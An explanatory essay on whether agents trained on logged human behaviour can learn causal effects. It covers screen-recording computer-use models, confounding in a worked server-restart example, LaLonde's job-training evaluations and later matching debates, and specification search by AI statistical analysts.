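# Can agents trained on logged human behaviour learn what their actions cause?

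## What a log of human actions does and does not show

An agent that learns from logged human behaviour is an AI system trained on records of people at work. Each record, called a logged trajectory, is a sequence of what a person saw, what they did and what they saw next. Such records exist for office computing, driving, medical treatment and much else, and using them spares developers the expense and risk of letting an untrained agent try things out. But if a person's reason for an action also affects how things turn out, the outcomes that followed the action in the log can differ from those that would follow if an agent took it regardless of that reason. Economists, statisticians and medical researchers have worked on this problem for decades under the name of causal inference, because they too have to learn the effects of actions from records of what people did.

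### Agents that learn from screen recordings

In February 2026 the company Standard Intelligence announced FDM-1, a model that operates a computer by producing key presses and mouse movements. The internet holds millions of hours of screen video, but almost none of it records which keys the person pressed. Standard Intelligence's *The First Fully General Computer Action Model* describes a three-step way round this. The company first used 40,000 hours of recordings labelled by contractors to train an inverse dynamics model, which infers an action from the frames before and after it. If a "K" appears on the screen, someone probably pressed K. Other actions become clear only later, such as a copy command, which leaves no visible trace until the person pastes. The company then used this model to label its 11 million hours of video. Finally, it trained FDM-1 on part of the labelled video to predict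 the next action from the preceding frames and actions.

The "FDM" in FDM-1 stands for "forward dynamics model", which is confusing because in robotics and control that term usually means a model that predicts the next state of the world from an action. FDM-1 predicts what the person would do next from the history so far.

The method seems to work as imitation. Standard Intelligence demonstrated the model shaping a gear in design software, finding a bug in a mock banking app and, after less than an hour of driving data, steering a car around a block in San Francisco. In the company's internal tests, training on inferred labels gave better mouse control than training on the contractors' own labels. Progress on typing was slower with the inferred labels, which the company attributes to labelling errors. These tests measure how well the model completes tasks, not how well it would predict the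 result of an action that the people in the videos would not have taken.

Meta tried to collect similar data from its own staff. In April, Roytburg (2026) reported in *Meta will start tracking employees’ screens and keystrokes to train AI tools* that the company was installing software on US employees' work computers to capture mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and some screenshots. A spokesperson said that "our models need real examples of how people actually use [computers]". According to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026), more than 1,800 employees signed a petition against the programme. In June, Meta let staff pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time. It then suspended the programme after an engineer discovered that people across the company could open the collected data, including private conversations. The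 programme was still suspended in mid-September, and Meta has not said whether it ever used the data to train a model.

Academic groups are collecting the same kind of data on a smaller scale. *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction* (2026) introduces a tool that records a volunteer's screen and input events in the background and writes a description of each action, such as clicking a particular folder.

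### Imitating, predicting and choosing

An agent might learn to act as people do, to predict what its own actions will cause, or to choose better than the people in the log did. Success at one of these tasks does not guarantee success at the others, because each requires the agent to estimate something different.

A policy gives the probability π(a | h) that an agent takes action a given the history h available to it. The policy that produced the log, usually a human one, is called the behaviour policy. Behaviour cloning uses supervised learning to train a new policy to predict the actions people took. Training usually penalises the policy by −log π(a | h) for each recorded action. The average penalty is lowest when π(a | h) equals P(a | h), the frequency with which people took action a after history h. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, cloning therefore reproduces the human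 frequencies. Outcomes enter the calculation only as part of the history for later actions.

P(y | a) is the probability of outcome y among the logged cases in which someone took action a. Predicting the consequences of an action requires the interventional effect, P(y | do(a)), which is the probability of y when something outside the usual course of events sets the action to a.

A log of human actions shows how often an outcome followed an action, but the action's effect does not depend on who chose to act in the recorded cases, or why. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) calls observing such outcomes "seeing" and intervening "doing", and it classes ordinary supervised learning as seeing. Its example of a question about doing is whether a vehicle will avoid an accident if it brakes hard. Drivers who braked hard in a log were mostly already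 in trouble, so their accident rate is a poor guide to what braking hard does.

To choose better than people did, an agent has to compare P(y | do(a)) across the actions available in its situation, and it needs a measure of which outcomes are good.

A model that predicts the future has not necessarily learned what its actions cause. Some recent robot systems, known as world-action models, first predict a future image or state and then infer the action that goes with it. *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (Yu, 2026) proves that this extra step does not change what the system is learning to do. Such a model draws a future y with probability P(y | h), then an action with probability P(a | h, y). Summed over all futures, the product is P(a | h), which is the target of behaviour cloning. Predicting the future first may still help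 in practice, since it lets developers use large video collections and gives the model more to learn from at each step, but it does not compare futures under different actions. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) also warns that a passive video model may predict some futures that the agent cannot bring about.

### A worked example

Suppose a company logs every server fault, whether staff restarted the server, and whether it recovered within the hour. Half of the faults are severe. Staff can tell which ones from experience or from a noise in the machine room, but the log does not record severity.

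| Type of fault | Share of faults | Staff restart | Recovery with restart | Recovery without restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 50% | 90% | 50% | 20% |
| Mild | 50% | 10% | 95% | 90% |

Restarting raises the recovery rate from 20% to 50% for severe faults and from 90% to 95% for the others. But staff mostly restarted severe faults. Of the faults they restarted, 90% were severe, so the recovery rate was 0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × 95% = 54.5%. Of the faults they left alone, only 10% were severe, so the rate was 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 90% = 83%. Someone who compared only these two overall rates would wrongly conclude that a restart lowers the chance of recovery by 28.5 percentage points.

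The interventional effect compares actions while holding the mix of faults fixed. If staff restarted every server, the recovery rate would be 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 95% = 72.5%. If they restarted none, it would be 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 90% = 55%. Restarting therefore raises the recovery rate by 17.5 percentage points.

The severity of a fault is a confounder, meaning that it influences both which action people take and how things turn out. A restart in the log is evidence that the fault was severe, but a sequence model acting as an agent can mistakenly treat its own decision to restart as evidence of severity too. Researchers call this error self-delusion.

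Economists usually describe the same problem with potential outcomes. *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* (Imbens and Xu, 2024) uses the example of a training programme. Each person has one level of earnings if they take part and another if they don't, and the programme's effect on that person is the difference. Nobody observes both. For the servers, write Y(1) for recovery with a restart and Y(0) for recovery without one. Among the faults that staff did restart, the average of Y(1) is 54.5% and the average of Y(0) is 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 90% = 27%. The restarts therefore raised recovery by 27.5 points, which is called the average effect on the treated. It exceeds 17.5 because staff concentrated on the severe faults, where restarting helps most.

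The misleading gap of −28.5 points in the log is the sum of two parts. The first is the benefit of restarting, which is 27.5 points. The second is a deficit of 56 points caused by the difference between the faults themselves. Without any restart, the restarted group would have recovered 27% of the time, while the group that staff left alone recovered 83% of the time.

In this case, an agent that chooses actions by their recovery rates in the log does worse than one that imitates staff. Staff achieve 68.75% recovery overall. A behaviour-cloned agent that has access only to what the log records will restart in half of all faults, chosen at random. This matches how often staff restart but not their judgement about when to do it, and the agent achieves 63.75%. An agent that picks whichever action has the better recovery rate in the log will never restart anything, and it achieves 55%. Restarting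 every time would achieve 72.5%, assuming restarts have no drawbacks.

More data of the same kind would not help, because a company where restarting is harmful could produce exactly the same log. Suppose that at a second company faults do not differ in severity, staff decide by tossing a coin, and 54.5% of servers recover with a restart and 83% without. Compared with the best policy at each company, always restarting lowers the recovery rate by 28.5 percentage points at the second, and never restarting lowers it by 17.5 points at the first. Restarting at random in about 38% of cases limits the loss to roughly 10.8 points at either company, and no policy based on the log alone can guarantee a smaller loss. Yu proves a general result of this type by constructing a family of two-action environments in which every learner restricted to observational data must fall short of the best policy in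 at least one. A single informative intervention is enough to remove the shortfall.

### When the log is enough

An analyst can estimate the effects of actions from a log if two conditions hold. The first, unconfoundedness, is that among cases alike in every recorded respect, the action taken is unrelated to how each action would have turned out. This condition fails in the server example, but it would hold if the log recorded severity and staff had no other private information. The analyst could then compare restarted and unrestarted faults within each type, average the two comparisons, and recover the 17.5 points.

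Overlap means that the log contains cases of the same recorded kind both with and without the action. If staff had restarted every severe fault, the log would contain no severe faults left alone, and the 20% recovery rate in the table would be impossible to learn from it, even if it recorded severity. *AnyGoal* (2026) points out that where people nearly always respond to a situation in the same way, a model meant to predict the effect of a given action can fit the data well without using the action. It then predicts what usually happens next, whatever action it is given.

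Analysts can check overlap in the data, but they cannot check unconfoundedness directly, because it concerns things the log leaves out. They have to judge it from what they know about how people came to act as they did. In some settings they know this well. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) notes that in fully instrumented simulators and many tabletop robot setups, the log contains all the information the controller had, and P(y | a) and P(y | do(a)) are equal. Unconfoundedness is harder to justify for models that learn from human video, because another model has inferred the actions and the recording omits much of what the person knew.

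Screen recordings probably fall somewhere between these cases. Standard Intelligence describes computer environments as nearly deterministic, and the immediate effect of a click or key press is usually visible in the next few frames, whatever the person's reasons for it. A model could plausibly learn from video alone that a certain menu item saves a file. It is much harder to learn this way whether restarting a server, issuing a refund or sending a reminder leads to a better result a day later, because people make such decisions using phone calls, memory and conversations that never appear on the screen. The company does not expect passive video to be enough for its longer-term aims. Standard Intelligence's *A Brief Fundraising Update* argues that models must actively explore new environments, and calls this a substantial shift from how developers train models now.

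### Why job training makes a good test

In the server example the right answer is known because the numbers are invented. A real log almost never comes with the right answer, so an analyst cannot tell when an estimate is wrong. The long debate among economists about job training is useful because a randomised experiment had already measured the effect. In the 1970s the National Supported Work programme offered up to a year of training and work placement to Americans with very poor job prospects, and its evaluators randomly assigned people to the programme or to a control group. The difference in later earnings between the two groups is the experimental benchmark. In 1986 Robert LaLonde replaced the control group with a comparison group drawn from general surveys and tested whether the statistical methods of the day could still find the benchmark. Imbens and Xu note that the data later became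 public, so other researchers have been able to test newer methods against the same benchmark. The problem is simpler than the one a computer-use agent faces, because each person has one yes-or-no action and one outcome, measured in dollars. That simplicity makes it easier to tell whether a wrong estimate comes from the method, the choice of people or unrecorded information.

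## Searching over specifications

An economist estimating the effect of a training programme from survey data has to decide whom to compare the trainees with, which characteristics to adjust for and what mathematical form the adjustment should take. A specification is one full set of these choices. When reasonable specifications give different answers, records of what people did may not be enough to choose between them. LaLonde's study of job training showed how far apart the answers could be.

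### The programme and its experiment

The National Supported Work programme guaranteed each trainee a temporary job. The Manpower Demonstration Research Corporation ran it in 15 cities and conducted the experiment in ten of them. The programme admitted women on long-term welfare, former drug addicts, ex-offenders and high school dropouts (LaLonde, 1986, *Evaluating the Econometric Evaluations of Training Programs with Experimental Data*). Trainees worked in crews of three to five and met often with a counsellor. Their pay started below the wage for a regular job and rose if they performed and attended well. In Hartford, some worked at a gas station and others at a printing shop. The guaranteed job lasted 9 to 18 months, depending on the group and the site, and then trainees had to find regular employment.

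The experiment randomly assigned 6,616 qualified applicants to training or a control group, so the two groups started out almost identical. In the year before training, women in the programme earned $393 on average and women in the control group $395.

LaLonde needed people with recorded earnings before and after the programme. Many participants had missed follow-up interviews, and the evaluators could afford to schedule the later interviews for only some participants. His final samples contained 600 trained women with 585 controls, and 297 trained men with 425 controls.

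In 1979 the trained women earned $4,670 on average and their controls $3,819, a difference of $851 (all amounts are in 1982 dollars). For men, the difference in 1978 was $886. These experimental benchmarks are not very precise. The 95% confidence interval runs from about $250 to $1,450 for the women and from about −$50 to $1,820 for the men. A survey-based estimate of $500 or $1,200 would therefore be compatible with the experiment, but an estimate of −$8,000 would not.

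### Replacing the control group

LaLonde kept the trainees and drew comparison groups from two national surveys. The Panel Study of Income Dynamics (PSID) interviews the same households year after year. The Current Population Survey (CPS) is larger, and LaLonde used a version that includes earnings from Social Security records.

LaLonde's broadest comparison groups for men contained 2,493 household heads from the PSID and 15,992 men from the CPS. Both groups had earned far more in 1975 than the trainees, who averaged about $3,100. The CPS men averaged about $13,700 and the PSID men about $19,100. LaLonde therefore also built narrower groups from people who met some of the programme's entry conditions. One contained 128 PSID men who were out of work when interviewed in the springs of 1975 and 1976, and who had earned about $2,600 in 1975. He had six comparison groups for men and eight for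 women in total.

He applied seven regression estimators to each group. All of them are versions of one equation:

Y₇₈ = α + δD + γY₇₅ + βX + ε

Y₇₅ and Y₇₈ are a person's earnings in 1975 and 1978 (for women, the later year is 1979). D equals 1 for trainees and 0 for everyone else. X stands for characteristics such as age, schooling and race, and ε is whatever the equation leaves out. δ is the estimated effect of the programme.

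The estimators differ in which variables X contains and in how they treat past earnings. Setting γ to 0 ignores past earnings, so δ is the gap in 1978 earnings, with or without an adjustment for X. Setting γ to 1 gives difference in differences, which compares how much the two groups' earnings grew. LaLonde ran this with and without an adjustment for age. He also estimated γ from the data, with and without X. The last estimator adds the other recorded characteristics, including marital status, number of children and whether the person had a job in 1976.

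Each version makes a different assumption about what the trainees would have earned without the programme. Difference in differences assumes that their earnings would have grown as much as the comparison group's. That is doubtful because trainees' earnings often fall shortly before they enrol, a pattern known as the pre-programme dip. Men in the experiment's treatment group earned $2,860 two years before training but only $1,472 in the year before it. People often look for help after losing a job or other bad luck, and many would recover without training.

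The women in the control group received no training, yet their average earnings rose by $2,942 between 1975 and 1979. Earnings in the broadest PSID group of women rose by only $713. A comparison with the PSID group would therefore credit the programme with most of the natural recovery. LaLonde's difference-in-differences estimate using that group was $3,097, compared with about $850 using the control group.

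Evaluators knew about the dip before LaLonde, but it is hard to correct for. Bell, Orr and colleagues (1995), in *Methods Used to Evaluate Employment and Training Programs in the Past*, point out that some people's earnings fall permanently, for example because employers no longer value their skills. Their earnings from before the fall are then a poor guide to what they would earn later. An analyst cannot tell from the records whether a fall is permanent or temporary. Following the trainees afterwards does not help, because any recovery combines the programme's effect with what would have happened anyway.

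### How widely the estimates varied

The table gives LaLonde's estimates for men, using the real controls and three of the six comparison groups.

| Estimator | Randomised controls | All PSID men | All CPS men | PSID men out of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in 1978 earnings | $886 | −$15,578 | −$8,870 | $697 |
| Same, adjusted for age, schooling and race | $798 | −$8,067 | −$4,416 | −$509 |
| Difference in differences | $847 | $425 | $1,714 | $242 |
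| Same, adjusted for age | $856 | −$749 | $195 | −$1,325 |
| Gap in 1978 earnings, adjusted for 1975 earnings | $897 | −$2,380 | −$1,543 | $629 |
| Same, also adjusted for age, schooling and race | $802 | −$2,119 | −$1,102 | −$552 |
| Adjusted for everything recorded | $662 | −$1,228 | −$805 | $397 |

The choice of estimator hardly matters with the randomised controls, but with the survey groups it can change the sign of the estimate. Of the 42 estimates for men across all six groups, 30 are negative, which would imply that the programme reduced men's earnings. Two are within $300 of the benchmark.

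The methods did somewhat better for women than for men, and better when they used earnings from before the programme. For women, most specifications that used past earnings overstated the effect, whereas the errors for men tended to go the other way.

Some choices that affect an estimate, such as how the dataset is assembled, don't appear in any equation. For *The Women of the National Supported Work Demonstration* (2015), Calónico and Smith rebuilt LaLonde's data on women from the original files because his version had not survived. They matched the size of his experimental samples exactly, but their broadest PSID group had 679 women where his had 595, and they could not determine why. He had used an earlier release of the survey, and either side might have made a mistake. In the rebuilt data, adjusting for 1975 earnings, age, schooling and race brought the estimates within $200 of the benchmark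 for both PSID groups they examined. In LaLonde's data, the same method missed by about $490 and $670. They were surprised by how well the adjustment worked. They also suspect that LaLonde's PSID group for men contains duplicate records.

### Modelling who takes part

The seven regressions can adjust only for characteristics in the data. LaLonde also tried a method that the economist James Heckman had developed for cases where unrecorded differences, such as motivation, affect both participation and earnings. It uses two equations:

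Y = δD + βX + ε

D = 1 if θZ + η > 0, and D = 0 otherwise

Z stands for recorded characteristics that affect participation, η for unrecorded influences on participation, and ε for unrecorded influences on earnings. If ε and η are correlated, an ordinary regression's estimate of the programme's effect will include some of the effect of these unrecorded influences.

The method has two steps. The analyst first estimates the probability that a person with given characteristics takes part, which is Φ(θZ) if η follows a normal distribution. Someone who joined despite a low estimated probability probably had strong unrecorded reasons to do so. The formula for the expected size of those reasons, usually called a correction term, is

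H = φ(θZ) / Φ(θZ) for participants

H = −φ(θZ) / (1 − Φ(θZ)) for everyone else

where φ is the normal density and Φ the cumulative normal distribution. In the second step, the analyst adds H to the earnings regression. Its coefficient picks up the influence of the unrecorded factors, and δ should then measure the programme alone.

H is hard to separate from the recorded characteristics used to calculate it, because those may already be in the earnings equation. The analyst needs a characteristic that affects participation but has no direct effect on earnings. Without one, the separation depends entirely on the exact shape of the normal distribution. LaLonde tried leaving various characteristics out of the earnings equation, including marital status, number of children and residence in a metropolitan area. His estimates ranged from $439 to $1,747 for women and from −$1,333 to $213 for men,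 depending on what he left out and which comparison group he used. They were generally closer to the benchmarks than the corresponding regression estimates, but an economist would still have had to choose from a wide range.

Calónico and Smith find the exclusions hard to defend, since it is not obvious why marital status, for instance, would leave earnings unaffected. They also identify a problem in the participation equation. LaLonde combined every available trainee with a small sample of the general population, so trainees were a much larger share of his data than of the country's population. He did not reweight the data to correct for this, so the estimated probabilities, and therefore H, were wrong.

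### Can tests find the right specification?

A defender of the survey methods could reply that no competent economist would have reported most of these numbers, an objection LaLonde took seriously. If an adjustment makes two groups comparable, their adjusted earnings should not differ in 1975, before the training. Specifications that fail this test are suspect, whatever their estimates for later years.

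The test does reject bad specifications, including some that happen to give good answers. Using PSID women who had been on welfare, and adjusting for age, schooling and race, LaLonde obtained an effect of $870, $19 from the benchmark. But with the same adjustment, the trainees earned about $1,500 less than the comparison group in 1975, so an economist without the experiment would have had good reason to reject the estimate. It came out right because the earnings of the untrained controls had recovered enough by 1979 to close nearly all of that gap.

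Economists would also have had reasons to reject difference in differences because of the dip. The remaining estimators, which adjust for 1975 earnings, give estimates for men that range from −$2,380 to $1,466.

Passing the test does not guarantee an accurate estimate either. One of LaLonde's comparison groups consisted of 118 PSID women who had received welfare in 1975 and were not working when interviewed in 1976. Their 1975 earnings were within $100 of the trainees', with or without adjustment. All seven regressions gave estimates between $2,915 and $3,145. These were about $2,100 too high, even though an analyst would normally find such close agreement reassuring.

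Calónico and Smith noticed a likely reason. Random assignment of the women began in January 1976, so the 1976 interview took place after some of them had entered the experiment. Choosing comparison women because they were out of work at that interview means choosing them partly by their outcomes. It probably selected women with poor prospects. They earned $1,602 on average in 1979, against $3,819 for the real controls. The problem does not show in the 1975 records, and one can find it only by looking at how the group was chosen.

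According to Bell and colleagues, LaLonde's results strengthened a rapidly growing preference among US policymakers for evaluating training programmes by experiment. But Heckman, Hotz and Dabós (1987) were more optimistic about nonexperimental methods in *Do We Need Experimental Data To Evaluate the Impact of Manpower Training*, and two of the three developed the case further two years later.

Heckman and Hotz (1989), in *Choosing among alternative nonexperimental methods for estimating the impact of social programs*, objected that the pessimists had never systematically discussed how to choose between competing estimators. They proposed testing each estimator's assumptions against the data and discarding those that failed. For example, an estimator might assume that people's earnings are steady over time apart from the effect of the programme. An analyst can check this with two or more years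 of earnings from before the programme, and with three or more can also check whether earnings vary at random around a steady trend. In their reanalysis of the job-training data, the tests eliminated the estimators that disagreed most with the experiment, and the remaining estimates were much closer to one another.

This was a fair reply to part of LaLonde's case. He had only one year of pre-programme earnings by calendar date, and he acknowledged that with more years, an economist using the tests might have reached better estimates. But Bell and colleagues note that other evaluators did not find the tests helpful. Imbens and Xu explain that the approach never caught on widely because many estimators fit the available data reasonably well but rely on different assumptions, and the tests offer no clear way to choose among those assumptions.

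Suppose, for example, that one economist believes the dip in men's earnings before training was temporary and another believes it was permanent. The first would expect earnings to return to about $2,860 a year without the programme, and the second would expect them to stay at about $1,472. Both accept the same record of earnings before the programme, so no test on that record can decide between them. Their predictions differ by $1,388, which is more than the benchmark effect of $886.

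Ten years after Heckman and Hotz, Dehejia and Wahba tried a different remedy, discarding the comparison men who did not resemble the trainees.

### Specifications in policy learning

Developers who train an agent on logged behaviour face similar choices. They pick an algorithm, settings such as the learning rate and network size, the training data, and a way of scoring the result. In *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) measured how much these choices matter. They trained 162,864 policies with ten algorithms on 114 datasets of robot control, navigation and Atari games, using nearly a million hours of graphics processor time.

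Some of the algorithms are forms of behaviour cloning, and others of offline reinforcement learning, which uses recorded rewards to look for a better policy without acting in the environment. For most combinations of algorithm and dataset, the researchers tried about 200 different settings. They scored each trained policy by running it in a simulator for 100 episodes.

No algorithm was best on every kind of task. ACT, an imitation method that predicts short sequences of actions, came first overall on the tasks with continuous movements. Behaviour cloning restricted to the better trajectories, one of the simplest methods, did best on Atari games. Tuning also changed the ranking of two offline reinforcement learning methods, IQL and BCQ. On 49 datasets where the researchers compared published settings with their own, IQL overtook BCQ once both had been tuned.

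Researchers often repeat a training run with several random seeds to show that their result is not a fluke, but this captures only part of the uncertainty. In 92% of the combinations that Omi and colleagues examined, changing the settings altered the score more than changing the seed did. Among the best quarter of settings, the two changes had similar effects, so the problem is worst for studies that try only a few settings.

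The choice of benchmark tasks also matters. The researchers drew thousands of random subsets from their 57 continuous-control datasets and ranked the algorithms on each. An algorithm other than the overall winner came first in about 25% of the subsets of 10 datasets and about 15% of the subsets of 20. They then searched for subsets of 10 or 12 datasets that favoured particular methods, and found one that put ACT clearly first, one that favoured BCQ and one that favoured Decision Transformer, which predicts actions from the history and a desired score. The original Decision Transformer paper used 12 datasets for its continuous-control tests, so a benchmark of ordinary size can be chosen to favour a particular method.

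For agents that learn from people, the most relevant comparison is between sources of data. Only seven of the datasets came from human control, and the rest came from trained policies, scripts, planners or mixtures of these. Omi and colleagues measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. Between different sources of data, τ averaged about 0.17, compared with about 0.26 between random groups of datasets of the same sizes. An algorithm that does well on data from machines may therefore not do well on human logs. Seven human datasets are too few to show with much confidence which algorithm suits human data best.

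These results vary for a different reason than LaLonde's did. He was estimating one fixed number, and unrecorded differences between people distorted many of his estimates. The JumpStart policies differ in how well they learned, and most of their training data came from controllers whose inputs the researchers could in principle record. The study is evidence that developers have many specifications to choose from and that the choice affects the result, but it does not measure how much hidden reasons for acting would mislead developers.

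Both cases need an outside check. Omi and colleagues could identify the good policies because they had simulators. A company that trains an agent on its employees' refund decisions or server repairs will often have nothing comparable. It can hold back part of the log and test how well each policy predicts what staff did, but that measures only imitation. Such a test could not have shown that the two companies in the server example needed opposite policies.

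Off-policy evaluation can partly replace a simulator because it uses the log to estimate how well a new policy would do. Omi and colleagues cite an earlier study of 2,560 policies in which one such method, fitted Q evaluation, could often rank the policies without running them. But off-policy evaluation has its own settings to choose, and it normally assumes unconfoundedness. If that assumption is false, the method can rank policies wrongly for the same reason that the policies went wrong.

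### AI analysts and false positives

AI systems now carry out statistical analyses and can try many specifications quickly. An analyst who sees each result before choosing the next specification may settle on one that looks good by chance. *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested how often this leads AI analysts to report effects that do not exist.

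The experiments used real outcomes from databases such as Amazon's product reviews, with some cases randomly labelled as treated. The labels had no influence on the outcomes, so the true effect was zero. Eleven language models each analysed 240 of these experiments. A model had ten rounds to write and revise a program that adjusted the estimated effect for a case's earlier history, such as a customer's past reviews. After every round, it received the estimate and its statistical significance. At the end, it had to tell a product team whether the effect was significant.

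A 95% confidence interval should exclude the true value about 5% of the time. The models' reported intervals excluded zero, the true value, in 11.1% of experiments overall, and in 9.6% to 12.5% depending on the model. The models' first analyses, which they chose before seeing any results, already had a false-positive rate of 7.5%. Searching added about 3.6 percentage points.

Ten independent tests would produce at least one false positive about 40% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰). The actual rate was much lower, probably because the ten analyses used the same cases and tended to give similar estimates. The models also did not always report the most significant result they had found.

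He and colleagues then divided each experiment into ten batches and required the model to fix its analysis of each batch before seeing that batch's results. The results then entered the final estimate permanently, and the model could use them only to improve its analysis of later batches. Under this rule, which the researchers call Lock Before Reveal, false positives fell to between 5.4% and 7.9%, or 6.8% overall, which is about the rate for an analysis with no search.

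The improvement seems to have come from the timing. When the researchers ran all the programs written under the rule on the complete data and reported the most significant result, the rate went back up to between 8.8% and 12.1%.

A more traditional safeguard is to use some of the data for the search and the rest for the final estimate. This also prevents the search from contaminating the result, but it wastes data. In separate experiments with a real effect, He and colleagues set aside three of the ten batches this way and got confidence intervals 2% to 7% wider than those from a simple analysis with no adjustment. A fuller version of their own method, which keeps every useful program it finds, gave intervals 13% to 17% narrower than those from the simple analysis.

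Fixing the analysis in advance works here because treatment was random. Any adjustment that uses only a case's earlier history, and is chosen without seeing the results, gives the right answer on average. Searching does harm by selecting estimates that look favourable by chance. In a log of human decisions, a specification can also be wrong on average, and choosing it in advance does not correct that error. An economist who had committed in advance to using LaLonde's 118 PSID women and adjusting for everything recorded about them would have reported an effect of $2,919, more than three times the benchmark.

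## How the choice of sample changed the answer

LaLonde had tried to make his comparison groups more like the trainees by keeping, for example, only men who were out of work, but the groups still differed in other ways. Dehejia and Wahba (1999), in *Causal Effects in Nonexperimental Studies*, used all the recorded characteristics to pick survey men who resembled the trainees, and got estimates within a few hundred dollars of the experimental benchmark. They also used only part of LaLonde's sample, and economists have argued ever since about how much of the success was due to the method and how much to the choice of sample.

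### Matching on the propensity score

The obvious way to find comparable people is to pair each trainee with someone who has the same characteristics, but this is easy only when there are few characteristics. Two yes-or-no characteristics sort people into four groups (Dehejia and Wahba, 2002), while ten would make 1,024, many of them empty. Age and earnings would add even more groups because they take far more than two values.

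The propensity score reduces all the characteristics X to a single number:

e(X) = P(D = 1 | X)

D again marks the trainees, so in LaLonde's data e(X) is the probability that a man with characteristics X is a trainee rather than a survey respondent. Rosenbaum and Rubin proved in 1983 that among people with the same score e(X), trainees and non-trainees have the same mix of characteristics. Suppose that unemployed men aged 20 and low-paid married men aged 30 both have a score of 0.2. One in five men of each type is then a trainee, so the ratio of one type to the other is the same among the trainees as among the survey respondents. If unconfoundedness holds given all the characteristics, it also holds given the score alone.

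Nobody knows the true scores, so the analyst must estimate them. Dehejia and Wahba began with a logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, to predict whether a man was a trainee from his age, schooling, race, marital status and earnings in 1974 and 1975. They sorted the men into bands by estimated score and checked whether the trainees and survey men within each band had similar characteristics. If not, they added squares and interactions of the characteristics to the regression and checked again. This search doesn't use earnings in 1978, so an analyst who settles on a score before looking at those earnings can't steer the search towards a particular answer.

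They then dropped the survey men whose scores fell outside the range of the trainees' scores, and estimated the effect in two ways. Stratification takes the difference in average 1978 earnings between trainees and survey men in each band, then averages these differences, giving each band a weight equal to its share of the trainees. Matching pairs each trainee i with the survey man m(i) whose score is closest:

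estimated effect = (1/n) Σ (Yᵢ − Yₘ₍ᵢ₎)

Here n is the number of trainees and Y is earnings in 1978. One survey man can be the match for several trainees, and in the broad PSID group, 56 men served as matches for all 185 trainees. Both calculations estimate the average effect on the treated.

Matching people on a single number can pair an unemployed 20-year-old with a married 30-year-old because their scores happen to agree. Such differences cancel out on average, but not necessarily in a particular dataset. In *Why Propensity Scores Should Not Be Used for Matching*, King and Nielsen argue that the procedure often makes the two groups less alike and the estimate more biased. They prefer methods that match people directly on their characteristics.

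### How close the estimates came

The benchmark for Dehejia and Wahba's sample is $1,794. The table gives their estimates with LaLonde's two broadest comparison groups.

| Method | All PSID men | All CPS men |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in 1978 earnings | −$15,205 | −$8,498 |
| Regression on all characteristics | $731 | $972 |
| Stratification on the score | $1,608 | $1,713 |
| Matching on the score | $1,691 | $1,582 |

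These estimates are much less precise than their closeness to the benchmark suggests. The PSID matching estimate has a standard error of $2,209, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about −$2,600 to $6,000. An unbiased method this noisy would often miss the benchmark by more than $103, so some of the agreement is probably luck. Adding a regression after matching reduced the standard error to roughly $800.

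Dehejia and Wahba also tried LaLonde's narrower groups, but the matches were worse. The trainees' earnings had fallen between 1974 and 1975, while those of the men matched from the narrower PSID groups had risen. Selecting men by whether they were working had removed some who were good matches in other respects. The estimates across all six groups ranged from $587 to $2,321, still a far smaller range than LaLonde's.

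### Which men were in the sample

Dehejia and Wahba wanted two years of earnings from before the programme, because one year cannot show whether a man's earnings had recently dipped. The surveys covered 1974, but the experiment had recorded past earnings by months before random assignment, not by calendar year. Months 13 to 24 before assignment are the calendar year 1974 for a man assigned in January 1976, but they run from December 1974 to November 1975 for a man assigned in December 1976.

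According to Calónico and Smith, Dehejia and Wahba dealt with this by keeping every man who entered between January and April 1976. Of the men who entered later, they kept only those with no earnings in months 13 to 24, presuming that someone without earnings in that period had probably earned nothing in 1974 either. This left 185 of LaLonde's 297 trainees and 260 of his 425 controls.

The rule uses only the month of assignment and earlier employment, so it does not undo the randomisation. The remaining trainees and controls are still comparable, and the difference in their later earnings is an unbiased estimate of the effect on men like them. But they are not typical of LaLonde's full sample. According to Imbens and Xu, the subsample contains 62% of his trainees, who earned about $1,530 on average in 1975, compared with $3,070 for all his trainees. Of the 185 trainees in the subsample, 71%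 were unemployed in 1974.

The benchmark also rose, from $886 to $1,794. If the men kept in the sample were about 62% of the total, then among the excluded men, trainees must have earned roughly $600 less than controls. The excluded group had only 112 trainees and 165 controls, so that figure is too imprecise to show that training harmed them. Still, it illustrates how much the measured effect of one programme can depend on whom the analyst includes.

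The extra year of earnings helped the older methods too. When Dehejia and Wahba ran LaLonde's fullest regression on their subsample without 1974 earnings, the estimates fell about $1,500 short of the benchmark with the PSID groups. Including 1974 earnings reduced the shortfall to about $1,000. Matching and stratification removed most of the remaining shortfall.

Without 1974 earnings, the new methods also lost much of their accuracy. Stratification gave estimates between −$1,023 and $482 with the PSID groups, but between $1,234 and $1,588 with the CPS groups. Dehejia and Wahba argued that different comparison groups should give similar answers if the data contain everything that matters, so an economist without an experiment can treat a large disagreement as a sign that something is missing.

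### Smith and Todd's objection

The main challenge came from Smith and Todd's 2005 paper, *Does Matching Overcome Lalonde's Critique of Nonexperimental Estimators?* They found that matching estimates for the programme were highly sensitive to the variables in the score and to the sample.

They objected in particular to the unequal treatment of men who entered late, who qualified for Dehejia and Wahba's sample only if they had earned nothing. They instead kept all the men who entered between January and April 1976, whatever they had earned, and dropped the rest. This early-assignment sample has 108 trainees and 142 controls, with two years of prior earnings that line up with the calendar better than Dehejia and Wahba's do. If those two years were what made matching work, it should have worked here, but Calónico and Smith report that the biases were consistently much larger.

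A likely reason is that Dehejia and Wahba's rule had added 77 trainees with no earnings in months 13 to 24, about two-fifths of their treatment group. Men with little or no recent work may be easier to match than men whose earnings have just collapsed, because it is clearer from the records what they would have earned without training. Calónico and Smith offer a similar explanation.

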